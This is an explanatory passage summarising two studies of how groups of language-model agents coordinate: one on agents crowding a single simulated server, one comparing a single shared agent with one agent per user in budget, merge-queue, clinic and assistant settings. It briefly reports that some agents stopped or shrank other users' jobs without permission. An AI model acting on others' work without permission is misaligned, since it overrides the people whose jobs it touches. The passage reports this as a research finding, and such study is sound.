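
Agents can also crowd a resource without learning from one another. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had language-model agents choose between two simulated servers. In the main test, nine agents each had one job and one last chance to submit it. Server A could process six jobs and server B two. All nine read the same record, which showed that A had recovered from a failure.

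Four of the five models sent almost every request to A, so about six jobs finished and B stood idle. Sending seven requests to A and two to B would have finished eight jobs, and an equilibrium in which every agent randomises would have finished an average of 7.29. Missing the equilibrium hurt these agents, whereas it did not hurt the drivers, because an agent that moved from A to B would have raised its chance of success from 67% to 100%. Claude Haiku 5.5 agents all chose A even when they knew that nine agents remained.

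The agents chose once and couldn't see each other's choices, so continuing adaptation can't be the cause. They read identical prompts and so responded in the same way. When Ezaki and colleagues put a different random number in each agent's prompt, without saying what it was for, GPT-6.1 Sol agents completed 7.25 jobs instead of 6. When all nine saw the same number, they completed only 5.12. Each agent had the same private aim in all these tests, so the difference came from whether the group shared an input. The numbers didn't help the Haiku agents, which still all chose A.

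A shared habit can also look like a learning cycle. In a test without a server failure, 16 GPT-6-Luna agents could see how many requests each server had received. In each of the 12 groups, all 16 agents chose server A, the ten it rejected all moved to server B, and the eight still waiting all went back to A.

### One agent per user or one for everyone

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a single agent that serves every user with a team in which each user has a separate agent. They used four simulated settings:

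- **Token budget:** Researchers share an overnight budget for AI computing that is too small for all their jobs.
- **Merge queue:** Four programmers want their code fixes merged before a deadline, but they share one or two test machines.
- **Clinic:** Urgent patients need appointments on a full calendar, so someone has to move routine patients and rebook them.
- **Personal assistant:** A group shares a food order or a booking, and one member has a special request.

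The table gives results for two Claude models when team members could message each other. For the first two settings, 100% is the most value anyone could have achieved. For the clinic, 100% means every urgent patient got an appointment in time and every displaced patient got a new one.

| Setting | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one per user | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one per user |
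|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the personal assistant setting, the single agent honoured the special request about twice as often as the teams. Messages helped a lot with the token budget, where teams without them achieved only 7% and 2%. But in the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages, perhaps because they could already share information through patient notes.

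The clinic's problem was largely the agents' habit of offering urgent patients a later day or a place on a waiting list instead of moving a routine appointment. Paliskara and colleagues told them to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers, and book before ending the call. The success rate rose to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5, higher than the rates for single agents, which worked without these instructions. Each patient still had a separate agent, so separate aims didn't prevent a good outcome.

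In the personal assistant setting, many agents acted before they had read their messages. The special request had almost always been sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had seen it only 47–67% of the time. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases and blocked checkout until the agent had read all its messages, the request survived in 73% of cases, compared with 46% in a plain rerun.

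Separate aims probably mattered more in the other two settings, where nobody was responsible for deciding whose work came first. As token-budget teams grew from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Claude teams of four and eight outperformed the single agent when they had a leader instructed to rank jobs by value. In the merge queue, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a leader once they knew the release manager's priorities. Some agents running other models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, but the group usually achieved more in total in those runs.

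Paliskara and colleagues didn't study how agents adapt to one another over repeated runs, so none of these tests shows that continuing adaptation causes harm. Their main comparison also can't isolate the effect of having separate aims, because the single agent not only has a different goal from the team members but also sees every request and never has to wait for a reply. To separate these causes, researchers could give every team member all the requests and change only whether it serves one user or the whole group. Repeating the task with the same agents and their records would then show whether they learn to share or keep disrupting each other's plans.
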